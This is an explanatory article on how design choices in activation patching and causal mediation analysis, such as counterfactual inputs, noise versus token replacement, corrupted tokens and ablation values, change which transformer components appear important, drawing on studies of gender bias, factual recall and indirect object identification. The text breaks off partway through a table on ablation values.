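# How experimental design choices change the results of causal mediation analysis in language models

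## How causal mediation analysis is applied to a language model

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. It was first used to study medical treatments and social policies. Since 2020, researchers have also applied it to language models, the programs that predict the next word of a text. In this setting, the intermediate variable is a part of the model. Researchers run the model on one prompt, replace that part's output with the output it had on a different prompt, and measure how much the prediction changes. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained neural networks compute.

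The number that causal mediation analysis gives for each part of a model depends on half a dozen design choices the experimenter makes beforehand. Understanding why requires some familiarity with the parts of a model and with the definition the number is meant to satisfy.

### The parts of a transformer

The models in this literature are nearly all transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token and its position, and this vector is the starting value of a running total that researchers call the residual stream. Every token position has its own. Each layer reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. For position i and layer l:

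h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h is the residual stream, a is what the layer's attention heads add and m is what its MLP adds.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that position and the earlier ones, and it "attends" most to the positions with the most weight. It then writes a transformed copy of the information there into the residual stream. GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019 and the source of much of the evidence, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. Researchers name a head by its layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately, and its units are called neurons.

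At the last position, the model converts the final residual stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each exponential by the sum of them all gives probabilities, so the difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If "Paris" has a logit 3 higher than "Rome", then "Paris" is about 20 times as likely, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

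An activation is the vector that a part of the model computes on a given input. A component is the part whose effect an experimenter wants to estimate, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a combination of these.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The definitions of total and direct effects come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose 2001 paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. These patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between taking it and not taking it, including any effect of the aspirin. The direct effect is the difference that remains when each patient's aspirin intake is held at the amount they would have taken without the drug.

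The indirect effect is harder to isolate because holding variables constant cannot remove the direct effect. Pearl's solution was to withhold the drug but give the patient as much aspirin, the mediator, as they would have taken under treatment. Any change in the outcome is then due to the aspirin that the drug would have prompted.

In notation, let x* be the reference condition (no drug) and x the new one (drug). Z(x) is the value that the mediator takes under x, and Y is the outcome. For a single patient:

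Total effect: TE = Y(x) − Y(x*)

Natural direct effect: NDE = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)

Natural indirect effect: NIE = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)

"Natural" means that the mediator takes a value it would have reached on its own, rather than one the experimenter chose.

Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not necessarily in other models. In one of his hypothetical examples, a patient takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug works on this patient only when aspirin is present. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. The indirect effect is also zero if aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. Yet the treated patient takes both and gets better. Transformers are far from linear, so their components can behave in the same way.

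### Gender bias in GPT-2

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the method from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 analysed causes in terms of what would have happened without them, through the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland to Pearl. A few researchers were already overwriting neurons in language networks in 2017 and 2018. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought mediation analysis to transformers and, according to Mueller and colleagues, made this sort of work popular.

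They studied gender stereotypes. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "she" than to "he", and they measured the bias as the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". The treatment, in Pearl's sense, is an edit that changes "nurse" to "man". In their worked example, the probabilities of "he" and "she" are 3.1% and 22.4% before the edit, a ratio of about 0.14. After the edit, they are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

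The mediator is a neuron or an attention head. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, Vig and colleagues ran "The nurse said that" with the neuron set to the value it has on "The man said that", and recomputed the ratio. To measure the direct effect, they ran "The man said that" with the neuron held at its "nurse" value. They built 2,873 such sentences from 17 templates and 169 professions, and overwrote neurons only at the word for the profession.

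The experiments on attention heads used a different kind of sentence. The prompt "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" can continue with "was caring" if "she" refers to the nurse, or with "was screaming" if "she" refers to the farmer. The edit replaced "she" with "he". The intervention then overwrote the head's attention weights, which determine how much the head draws from each token, rather than overwriting the head's output directly.

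GPT-2 small had an average total effect of 112 on the profession sentences, while a copy with random weights had 0.12, so the bias comes from training. On the nurse-and-farmer sentences, overwriting ten well-chosen heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as overwriting all 144, as many of the other heads reduced the effect. This suggested that a behaviour might be located in a small part of a model, and a good deal of later work has tried to find where particular behaviours are located.

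### Clean, counterfactual and patched runs

Most later experiments follow a three-run procedure. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses this procedure and calls it causal tracing. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains it with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in".

1. The clean run. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations of all the components of interest. The correct next word is "Paris".
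2. The counterfactual run. The experimenter runs the model on an altered prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and records the output. The correct next word is now "Rome".
3. The patched run. The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but at one component replaces the activation with the one stored from the clean run. The model computes everything downstream of that component afresh from the altered value.

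If patching moves the prediction back towards "Paris", the component carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers usually call this procedure activation patching, and many call the altered prompt the corrupted prompt.

In Pearl's formula, the Colosseum prompt is the reference x*, the Eiffel Tower prompt is x, and the component is Z. The patched output minus the counterfactual output is then exactly Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*). Patching from the clean run into the counterfactual run, as here, is called denoising. Noising patches a counterfactual activation into the clean run, and it can give a different result for the same component. Some of the literature calls the noising result the "natural indirect effect" and the denoising result the "pure indirect effect". This is confusing because, with the roles given above, Pearl's definition of the natural indirect effect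 gives the denoising result.

Raw effects are awkward to compare between prompts, so experimenters often normalise them. Zhang and Nanda take the logit difference (LD), the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, and compute:

normalised effect = (LD patched − LD counterfactual) / (LD clean − LD counterfactual)

In an invented example, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 3 in the clean run and −1 in the counterfactual run. Patching one head brings this difference to 1, which closes half of the gap between the runs, so the head's normalised effect is (1 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. "Paris" is 20 times as likely as "Rome" in the clean run, about a third as likely in the counterfactual run and 2.7 times as likely after the patch.

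A value of 0 means that the patch did not change the logit difference, and a value of 1 means that it fully restored the clean logit difference. The value is negative when a component pushes against the right answer, and it can in principle exceed 1. The experimenter repeats the third run for every component and typically plots the results as a heat map of layers against heads. For the attention heads of GPT-2 small, this takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts. The 144 values need not sum to 1, for the same reason that Pearl's direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total effect.

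### Factual recall

One of the two recurring test cases is factual recall, in which the model completes sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". A claim by Meng and colleagues made it famous.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" studies GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on 1,000 factual statements that the model completes correctly. It corrupts the subject of each statement by adding random noise to the subject's token vectors, rather than substituting a different subject. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token vectors and is drawn ten times per statement. It cuts the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a reported total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The paper then restores clean activations, one token position and layer at a time.

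Restoration helped in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, since the answer has to appear there. The other was the last token of the subject ("Needle", in a prompt about the Space Needle) in the middle layers, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 alone recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so ten neighbouring layers were restored together. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLP outputs and only 1.6 for attention outputs.

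Meng and colleagues inferred from this pattern that when the model processes the last token of a subject, the MLPs in its middle layers retrieve stored properties of that subject and add them to the residual stream. In their account, attention in higher layers later carries the result to the end of the prompt. They saw similar patterns in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though not in every sentence. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last token.

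As a further test, they rewrote the weights of a single middle MLP so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris, and such edits carried over to paraphrases. A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a new fact but doesn't prove that the old fact was stored there, so the evidence for the location comes mainly from the patching.

### Indirect object identification

The other test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. The prompt "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" should end in "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task because it has a simple solution, which is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the correct name exceeded its logit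 for the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and was higher 99.3% of the time.

Researchers still use this task with this model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses them because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways and earlier work allows comparison. It reports 79.7% accuracy, well below 99.3%, but the higher figure measures only how the model ranks the two names against each other.

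For contrast, Wang and colleagues used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no answer is right. They traced a circuit, a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour, by working backwards from the logits. The circuit contains 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

In the example above, the computation starts at the second "John", where Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction Heads supply the same signal, but this takes two steps. First, a Previous Token Head copies information about "John" onto the token right after the first "John". An Induction Head at the second "John" then matches the name against that copy and attends to the token that holds it.

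At the end of the prompt, four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) receive the signal from the second "John" and pass it to the three Name Mover Heads, which then attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) copy the names they attend to into the output. With "John" suppressed, they give the correct name 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues fed them individual names and looked at which tokens their output favoured. The input name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

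The remaining two groups are the Negative and Backup Name Mover Heads. Negative Name Mover Heads (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names but lower the scores of those names, including the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the loss from confident mistakes. Backup Name Mover Heads normally do not move the right name to the output. But when the experimenters disabled all three Name Movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They labelled the eight strongest of these heads as backups. Someone who measured only this drop would have concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter.

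The evidence is weaker for some groups of heads than for others. Wang and colleagues say they skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. They left the MLPs intact throughout. To test the circuit as a whole, they replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name prompts. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

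### The choices behind a number

The gender-bias, factual-recall and IOI studies all patched activations, but they shared almost no design decisions. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) compare them with four studies from 2023: Conmy and colleagues' ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits; Heimersheim and Janiak's circuit for completing Python docstrings; Hanna and colleagues' work on how GPT-2 judges which number is greater; and Nanda and colleagues' study of how models recall facts about sports players. Miller and colleagues describe each method by six choices.

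Patching a node replaces a component's whole output, so everything downstream receives the change. Patching an edge changes only what one component passes to one other component, and patching a path changes what travels along a chain of components. The table's last column shows whether the experimenter patches the circuit itself or everything outside it (its complement).

| Study | Parts of the model | Unit patched | Replacement value | Token positions | Run patched | Set patched |
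|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues (gender bias) | heads, neurons | node | clean activation | all | counterfactual | circuit |
| Meng and colleagues (factual recall) | layers | node | clean activation | specific | counterfactual | circuit |
| Wang and colleagues (IOI) | heads | path to discover, node to evaluate | mean | specific | clean | complement |
| Conmy and colleagues (ACDC) | heads, MLPs | edge | counterfactual activation | all | clean | complement |
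| Heimersheim and Janiak (docstrings) | heads | node | clean activation | specific to discover, all to evaluate | counterfactual | circuit |
| Hanna and colleagues (greater-than) | heads, MLPs | path | counterfactual activation | all | clean | complement |
| Nanda and colleagues (sports players) | heads, MLPs | path | counterfactual activation | specific | clean | complement |

No two rows are the same, but some are close. The greater-than study differs from ACDC only in patching paths rather than edges, and from the sports study only in its token positions. The row for Vig and colleagues is debatable in two places. They ran the original sentence about the nurse and inserted activations from the edited sentence about the man, so "clean activation" fits only if the edited sentence is considered the clean one. Their neuron experiments also intervened at a single word rather than at every token.

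The table leaves out the counterfactual input and the output metric, the second of which Miller and colleagues treat separately. For the counterfactual input, Vig and colleagues used an edited word, Meng and colleagues used noise, and Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names. Their output metrics were, respectively, a ratio of probabilities, a single probability and a logit difference. ACDC used the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole predicted distribution has shifted. When Miller and colleagues varied such choices on the IOI circuit, the 87% figure changed considerably.

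In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, and much of Pearl's paper concerns the assumptions that let researchers estimate effects anyway. Vig and colleagues point out that language models don't have this problem. The weights are fixed, so an experimenter can run the same sentence under any intervention and read off the result. For a given pair of prompts, intervention and metric, the experimenter can calculate the effect directly, and repeating the calculation gives the same answer. Differences in results between experimental designs are therefore not measurement error in the usual sense.

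A total effect is specific to the prompt pair and intervention used to measure it. When Vig and colleagues replaced the profession with "person" instead of "man" and scored the pronoun "they", the total effect in GPT-2 small was 7.5 rather than 112. Both figures are correct, but they measure different effects, and neither is on the same scale as the 18.6 percentage points in the factual-recall study. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2024), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models*, argue that without an absolute scale researchers can rank effects but not compare their sizes across studies.

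The measured effect of a single component also depends on which prompts are compared. For example, a head that only marks that the next word should be a city would have the same activation on "The Eiffel Tower is in" as on "The Colosseum is in", so patching it from one run into the other would have exactly zero effect. If the second prompt called for a date instead, the same head may have a large effect.

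## Choosing the counterfactual input

If a component has the same activation on both inputs, its measured effect is zero, no matter how heavily the model relies on it. For example, a head that only marks that a city should come next will show no effect if both inputs call for a city. The choice of counterfactual input therefore determines which components can show an effect. A component whose activation differs between the two inputs can still have no effect, because later layers may not use the difference.

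Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how the choice of counterfactual input affects what patching locates, using the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The activations on this prompt encode many things, such as that the text is in English, concerns the Colosseum and states a location. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so it locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark and recall facts about it. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language instead. The model may use the same components to recall the fact in both languages, in which case this pair shows where the model represents the language but not where it recalls the fact. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the parts that determine which property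 of the Colosseum the model looks up.

Another of their pairs is "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It doesn't find the components that establish that the answer should be a country, even though the model may well need them to answer.

### What a small edit changes

Even a one-word edit can change several things at once. This is easy to see in the IOI task because its prompts are so simple. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, lists eight counterfactuals for a prompt about Nick and John at a car dealership. The prompt ends with "Nick offered a nail to" and should continue with "John". Five of the eight are below, and the other three combine new names with the swaps.

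| Edit | Names in order | Right answer | Place of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nick, John, Nick | John | second |
| New names throughout | Max, Fred, Max | Fred | second |
| First two names swapped | John, Nick, Nick | John | first |
| Last name changed to the other name | Nick, John, John | Nick | first |
| Both of these changes | John, Nick, John | Nick | second |
| Last name changed to an unrelated name | Nick, John, Bob | none | none |

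Changing the last name from "Nick" to "John" changes the right answer and also moves it from second position to first. A head with a large effect on this pair might therefore carry the name itself or only its position. Replacing all the names with new ones keeps the position fixed, so a head that carries only the position shows no effect.

Swapping the first two names changes their positions but not the correct answer, which makes the normalised effect unreliable for finding the position heads. The logit of "John" minus the logit of "Nick" should be about the same in both runs. The normalised effect divides by the difference between the runs, so it is meaningless when that difference is close to zero. A usable pair of inputs has to change the model's output as well as the component's activation.

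Substituting an unrelated name is the only edit in the table that removes the repetition, so the other edits are unlikely to reveal heads that merely detect a repeated name. The benchmark's label for this prompt, "ABC", can be confusing because it is also the usual name for Wang and colleagues' counterfactual, which replaced all three names.

MIB assigns each prompt a fixed counterfactual, which keeps evaluation consistent, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition built on the benchmark. This makes scores comparable between methods, but the choice of counterfactual can still affect them.

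Multiple-choice questions have a similar ambiguity, because the right option has both a letter and some content. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, patch with two counterfactuals, one that changes the letter of the right option and one that changes its content. Citing Miller and colleagues, they write that the counterfactual "essentially defines the task". In other experiments, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off an activation, to identify the right option. They shuffled the letters but left the options in order. Right after the last option, a probe on the middle layers could identify the position of the right option but not its letter. The letter became readable only in later layers, near the end of the prompt. A letter-changing pair should therefore point to a later stage of the computation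 than a content-changing pair, even though both concern the answer.

A well-chosen pair of prompts can also distinguish between two explanations of a patch's effect. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a language model picks the larger of two numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the clean prompt contains 80 and 50, and the counterfactual prompt replaces the 80 with 20, so the correct answer changes from 80 to 50. The experimenter then patches a clean activation into the counterfactual run. If the activation encodes the answer itself, the model should output 80. If it encodes only the position of the larger number, the model should output 20, which is now the smaller number. The model outputs the smaller number. The paper therefore scores patches by comparing 20 with 50, since a patch that only reinserted the clean value could not raise the score for 20.

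Natural language rarely allows pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that replacing a single word, for example to change a patient's gender, also shifts the prompt's vocabulary, grammatical relations and token statistics. No unique altered prompt corresponds to a change of gender, so "the effect of gender" is imprecise even when the edit is precise. Vig and colleagues' edit from "nurse" to "man" has this problem because it both changes the gender and removes the profession. A neuron with an effect on that pair could be responding to either change.

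### Noise and token replacement

All these counterfactuals are ordinary text. Meng and colleagues, studying factual recall, instead added random noise to the original prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared the two approaches.

In their noise condition, Zhang and Nanda follow Meng and colleagues and add Gaussian noise of three standard deviations to the token vectors of the key words. In their replacement condition, symmetric token replacement, they swap the key words for similar ones with the same number of tokens, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. A replaced prompt has its own correct answer ("Rome" for the Colosseum), which the logit difference compares with the original answer. A noised prompt has no such answer, so they use the one from the matching replacement prompt.

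The factual recall dataset contains 145 pairs of prompts drawn from Meng and colleagues' data. The two prompts in a pair have the same length but different answers. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" is paired with "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", and a prompt about the baseball player Honus Wagner is paired with one about the football coach Don Shula. Some pairs match only loosely, such as a pair about continents that uses the mountain Schreckhorn and the country Afghanistan. GPT-2 XL gives the right answer an average probability of 49.0%. Each prompt served once as the clean input and once as the counterfactual.

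They then restored clean MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaks clearly around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had reported, but with replacement the peak is hardly noticeable. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak is two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. The contrast appears with both probability and logit difference, and it also appears in GPT-2 large.

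This matters because the peak was a main reason for locating factual recall in the middle MLPs. Zhang and Nanda explicitly decline to call the noise results illusory or overly inflated, and both results could be right. Noise damages everything the model knows about the subject, including that it is a landmark. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with a temple in Kyoto changes only the city, since both are landmarks. If the middle MLPs supply both the general and the specific information, restoring them should recover more after noise than after replacement. Zhang and Nanda did not test this explanation and offer a different one.

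Noise does not always give the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison on arithmetic with GPT-J. Each prompt gave two worked sums and asked for a third. They corrupted the two numbers in the third sum, either with noise or by substituting other random numbers, then restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token. Substitution gave the sharper peak for addition and subtraction, by a factor of up to four, but the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. Zhang and Nanda describe the sensitivity to corruption method as "rather unpredictable", and these results don't provide a fixed factor to correct for it.

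Zhang and Nanda used the IOI task to compare which heads in GPT-2 small are detected with each corruption method. In 500 prompts, they corrupted the second occurrence of the repeated name. For the replacement method, they changed it to the other name, so "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" became "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to". They then patched the 144 heads one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

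When effects are measured by logit difference, noise and replacement detect the same seven heads, and noise also detects 3.0, a Duplicate Token Head. They disagree more when effects are measured by probability. Noise then misses the S-Inhibition Head 8.10 and the Name Mover 9.9, which replacement finds, and detects three heads that replacement does not, 3.0 as helpful and 0.10 and 11.10 as harmful. All of these heads belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit, so neither method picks out obviously irrelevant parts of the model.

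The threshold probably exaggerates some of the differences. It depends on the spread of effects in each experiment, so a head can drop off the list because other heads' effects grow, even if its own effect stays the same.

### Whether noise breaks the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda explain the gap by arguing that noise takes the model off-distribution, producing inputs and activations unlike those in normal use. A token vector with that much noise added does not correspond to any word or resemble anything in the training data, so the model's components may respond in ways that have little to do with how they process text. "The Colosseum is in" is an ordinary prompt, which the model processes normally.

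In the IOI circuit, the Name Mover Heads give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name on clean prompts. After replacement, this pattern survives with the roles of the two names swapped, as it should, because the other name is now the correct answer. After noise is added, the heads give 0.26 to the originally correct name and 0.21 to the repeated one.

This split is weak evidence by itself. If noise has erased the second "John", the input no longer shows which name occurred twice, so even an intact mechanism would have no basis for favouring either name. The same would presumably happen in an ordinary sentence with three different names.

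Their next test is more convincing. The S-Inhibition Heads' outputs determine which name the Name Movers avoid, so restoring the clean outputs should repair the prediction. After replacement, the normalised logit difference returns to 1.04, where 1 is full recovery. After noise, it reaches only 0.49, and the Name Movers' attention does not return to its normal pattern. Since the S-Inhibition signal is clean in both cases, something else must still be interfering with the Name Movers after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that other corrupted information reaches them, but they did not trace it and call their evidence tentative.

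Head 0.10, one of the Duplicate Token Heads, is the other anomaly. Wang and colleagues found that it helps the model on clean prompts, but when Zhang and Nanda restored its clean output in the noised run, performance got worse. This negative effect is large enough to detect with probability and KL divergence, but weaker with logit difference. They did not see it at all with replacement. From the noise results alone, an experimenter would have classified a helpful head as harmful. The negative effect likely occurs because 0.10 is in the first layer and reads the noised vectors directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappears under noise.

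Noise also gave less clean results than replacement on two further tasks. One was completing Python docstrings, tested with 200 prompts on a four-layer attention-only model. Both methods found the two heads that move the missing argument name to the end of the prompt, regardless of the metric. With logit difference as the metric, however, noise also produced several extra detections, including four harmful heads at the last position.

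The other task was greater-than in GPT-2 small, where the model must complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. On 300 prompts, scored by logit difference, replacement detected five heads and noise detected eight, with only three in common. Zhang and Nanda consider the replacement results more reasonable because four of the five heads also appear in earlier studies of this task by Hanna and colleagues and by Conmy and colleagues. This comparison somewhat favors replacement, because Zhang and Nanda took their edit, which changes the starting year to one ending in "01", from those same studies. Some of the agreement may come from sharing a counterfactual.

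### Which tokens to change

A prompt often has more than one key word, and the experimenter has to decide which to alter. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show how this choice changes the result. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron at that position responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Suppose an experimenter patches activations from a counterfactual prompt into the clean run. If the counterfactual prompt replaces "Nobel", patching either the head or the neuron has an effect. If it replaces only "Peace", the head still copies "Nobel", so its output does not change and only patching the neuron has an effect.

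Zhang and Nanda found a difference of this kind in GPT-2 small. Their first IOI experiment missed two of the three Name Mover Heads, 9.6 and 10.0, with every combination of corruption method and metric, a serious omission because these heads write the answer into the output. They then altered the first two names and kept the second occurrence of the repeated name. When the names are replaced, the counterfactual becomes something like "When Alice and Bob went to the office, John gave a book to". The table shows the heads they detected by logit difference, again over 500 prompts.

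| Names altered | Method | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second occurrence of the repeated name | replacement | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second occurrence of the repeated name | noise | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First two names | replacement | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| First two names | noise | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

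Altering the first two names finds all three Name Movers and both Negative Name Movers but no other heads, so the S-Inhibition Heads no longer appear. Most other combinations of method and metric also find the three Name Movers. The exception is replacement scored by probability, which finds only head 9.9.

For this task, the choice of token changes the set of heads more than the choice between noise and replacement does, as measured by the Jaccard index (the number of heads two sets share, divided by the number of distinct heads across both). The sets in the first two rows, where only the method differs, share seven of eight heads, an index of 0.88. The sets in the two replacement rows, where only the altered names differ, share three of nine, or 0.33. The method matters more in the greater-than task, where the noise and replacement sets share three of ten heads, or 0.30, although both methods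 corrupted the same token.

The structure of the circuit explains most of the pattern. In the Alice-and-Bob prompt, "Mary" does not occur. Restoring an S-Inhibition Head can at best steer the Name Movers towards "Bob", who takes Mary's position, which does not raise the score of "Mary". Restoring a Name Mover's clean output adds "Mary" directly. If the second "John" is changed to "Mary" instead, both names remain in the prompt, and the S-Inhibition Heads determine which one the Name Movers copy. Restoring one of those heads can therefore reverse the prediction. Zhang and Nanda similarly suggest that altering the repeated name traces either the value of the answer or its position, while altering the first two names traces only the values.

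Neither set of heads is wrong, but a researcher who ran only the first experiment might have reported a circuit with a single Name Mover, and one who ran only the second would have found no mechanism for choosing between the names. Zhang and Nanda advise trying several choices of token where the task allows it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small edits during exploration, to narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit supposedly handles.

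### When a matched prompt is hard to find

Token replacement requires pairing each prompt with another that has the same number of tokens and preferably a similar subject, which limits how many prompts can be used. Zhang and Nanda's paired dataset has 145 pairs, while Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 statements with noise. Some prompts may have no suitable partner, for example because the subject has an unusual number of tokens or no close analogue. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement whenever possible and accept noise when no partner exists.

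Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently, partly because it sometimes fails to corrupt the prompt effectively. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) still used noise to study how irrelevant context leads models to wrong answers. It applied noise of three standard deviations to the subject and object in the context, or to the subject of the question, in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models.

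Meng and colleagues checked whether their traces depended on the type of noise. When they reduced the noise from three standard deviations of the token vectors to one, the total effect became so small that they could hardly make out the effects of individual components. Uniform noise between minus three and plus three standard deviations produced smaller effects that they could still trace. The smaller effects are unsurprising, since the standard deviation of this noise is only about 1.7 times that of token vectors. They also drew noise with the same mean and covariance as real token vectors, which should keep the corrupted vectors somewhat closer to normal ones. The effects were again smaller but large enough to trace.

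They also checked whether the peak at the last token of the subject was an artefact. That token was also the last one they had corrupted, and perhaps any last corrupted token would look important. So they corrupted the token after the subject as well. The effects shrank somewhat, but the peak stayed at the last token of the subject.

These checks make it unlikely that the peak depends on one noise distribution. But they all use noise, and none puts a different real subject in the prompt, so they don't explain why the peak nearly disappears when Zhang and Nanda do that.

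### Different heads need not mean different mechanisms

Finding different heads with two counterfactuals does not necessarily mean that the model uses two mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, although they varied how common the prompt tokens were, not the type of counterfactual. The task was always to copy a sequence, so after "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model should output "D". They sorted tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control condition. They then ran the ACDC search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

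Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with different connections for rare and common tokens. When they tested each circuit on the other frequency bands, the connections that differed helped there too, which suggests that the model had not specialised by frequency. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same band also gave different circuits. Apparently, several sets of connections work equally well, and small changes in the input affect which one the search finds.

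To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and one that required a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule. In those six models, the circuits differed in what they computed as well as in their connections.

The same test would work for counterfactuals. An experimenter who finds one set of heads with noise and another with replacement can check whether each set also accounts for the behaviour on the other kind of input. If it does, the two sets are probably incomplete descriptions of one mechanism. In IOI, Wang and colleagues had examined the heads' attention patterns and outputs, which provides independent evidence about what the heads do. The Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads are different parts of one circuit, and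 each choice of names revealed a different part.

There is less evidence from larger models. The largest model in Zhang and Nanda's comparison is GPT-J. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) includes Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, but it studies how far noising and denoising agree. In GPT-2 small, the two methods rank attention heads almost identically when the counterfactual swaps the names in an IOI prompt, but much less similarly when it introduces unrelated names.

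## Choosing the value that replaces an activation

Instead of copying activations from a counterfactual input, an experimenter can overwrite a component's activation with any vector of the right length, such as zeros or an average over many prompts. Researchers call this ablation when the goal is to find out how the model performs without the component. The choice of vector determines how much information the component loses, and some vectors also introduce information that was not in the prompt.

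### Four replacement values

Let M(x) be the model's output on prompt x, and let A(x) be the activation of component A on that prompt. M(x; A = a) is the output on x when the experimenter replaces A's activation with a. X and X′ are two independent random draws from the task's prompts, and E is the average over these draws.

Zero ablation: M(x; A = 0)

Mean ablation: M(x; A = E[A(X′)])

Resample ablation: M(x; A = A(X′))

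Optimal ablation: M(x; A = a*), where a* is the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X; A = a), M(X))]

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with the constant that minimizes the average KL divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the full model's. They have no formula for this constant, so they start from the activation's mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

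Many papers also use "resample ablation" to mean copying an activation from a matched counterfactual prompt. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation and distinguish it from copying an activation from a randomly drawn prompt, because a matched prompt shares most of its words with the original and a random one may not.

| Replacement value | What it removes | What remains or comes in |
|---|---|---|
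| Zero | everything, including what is the same on every prompt | a value that later layers may never have received |
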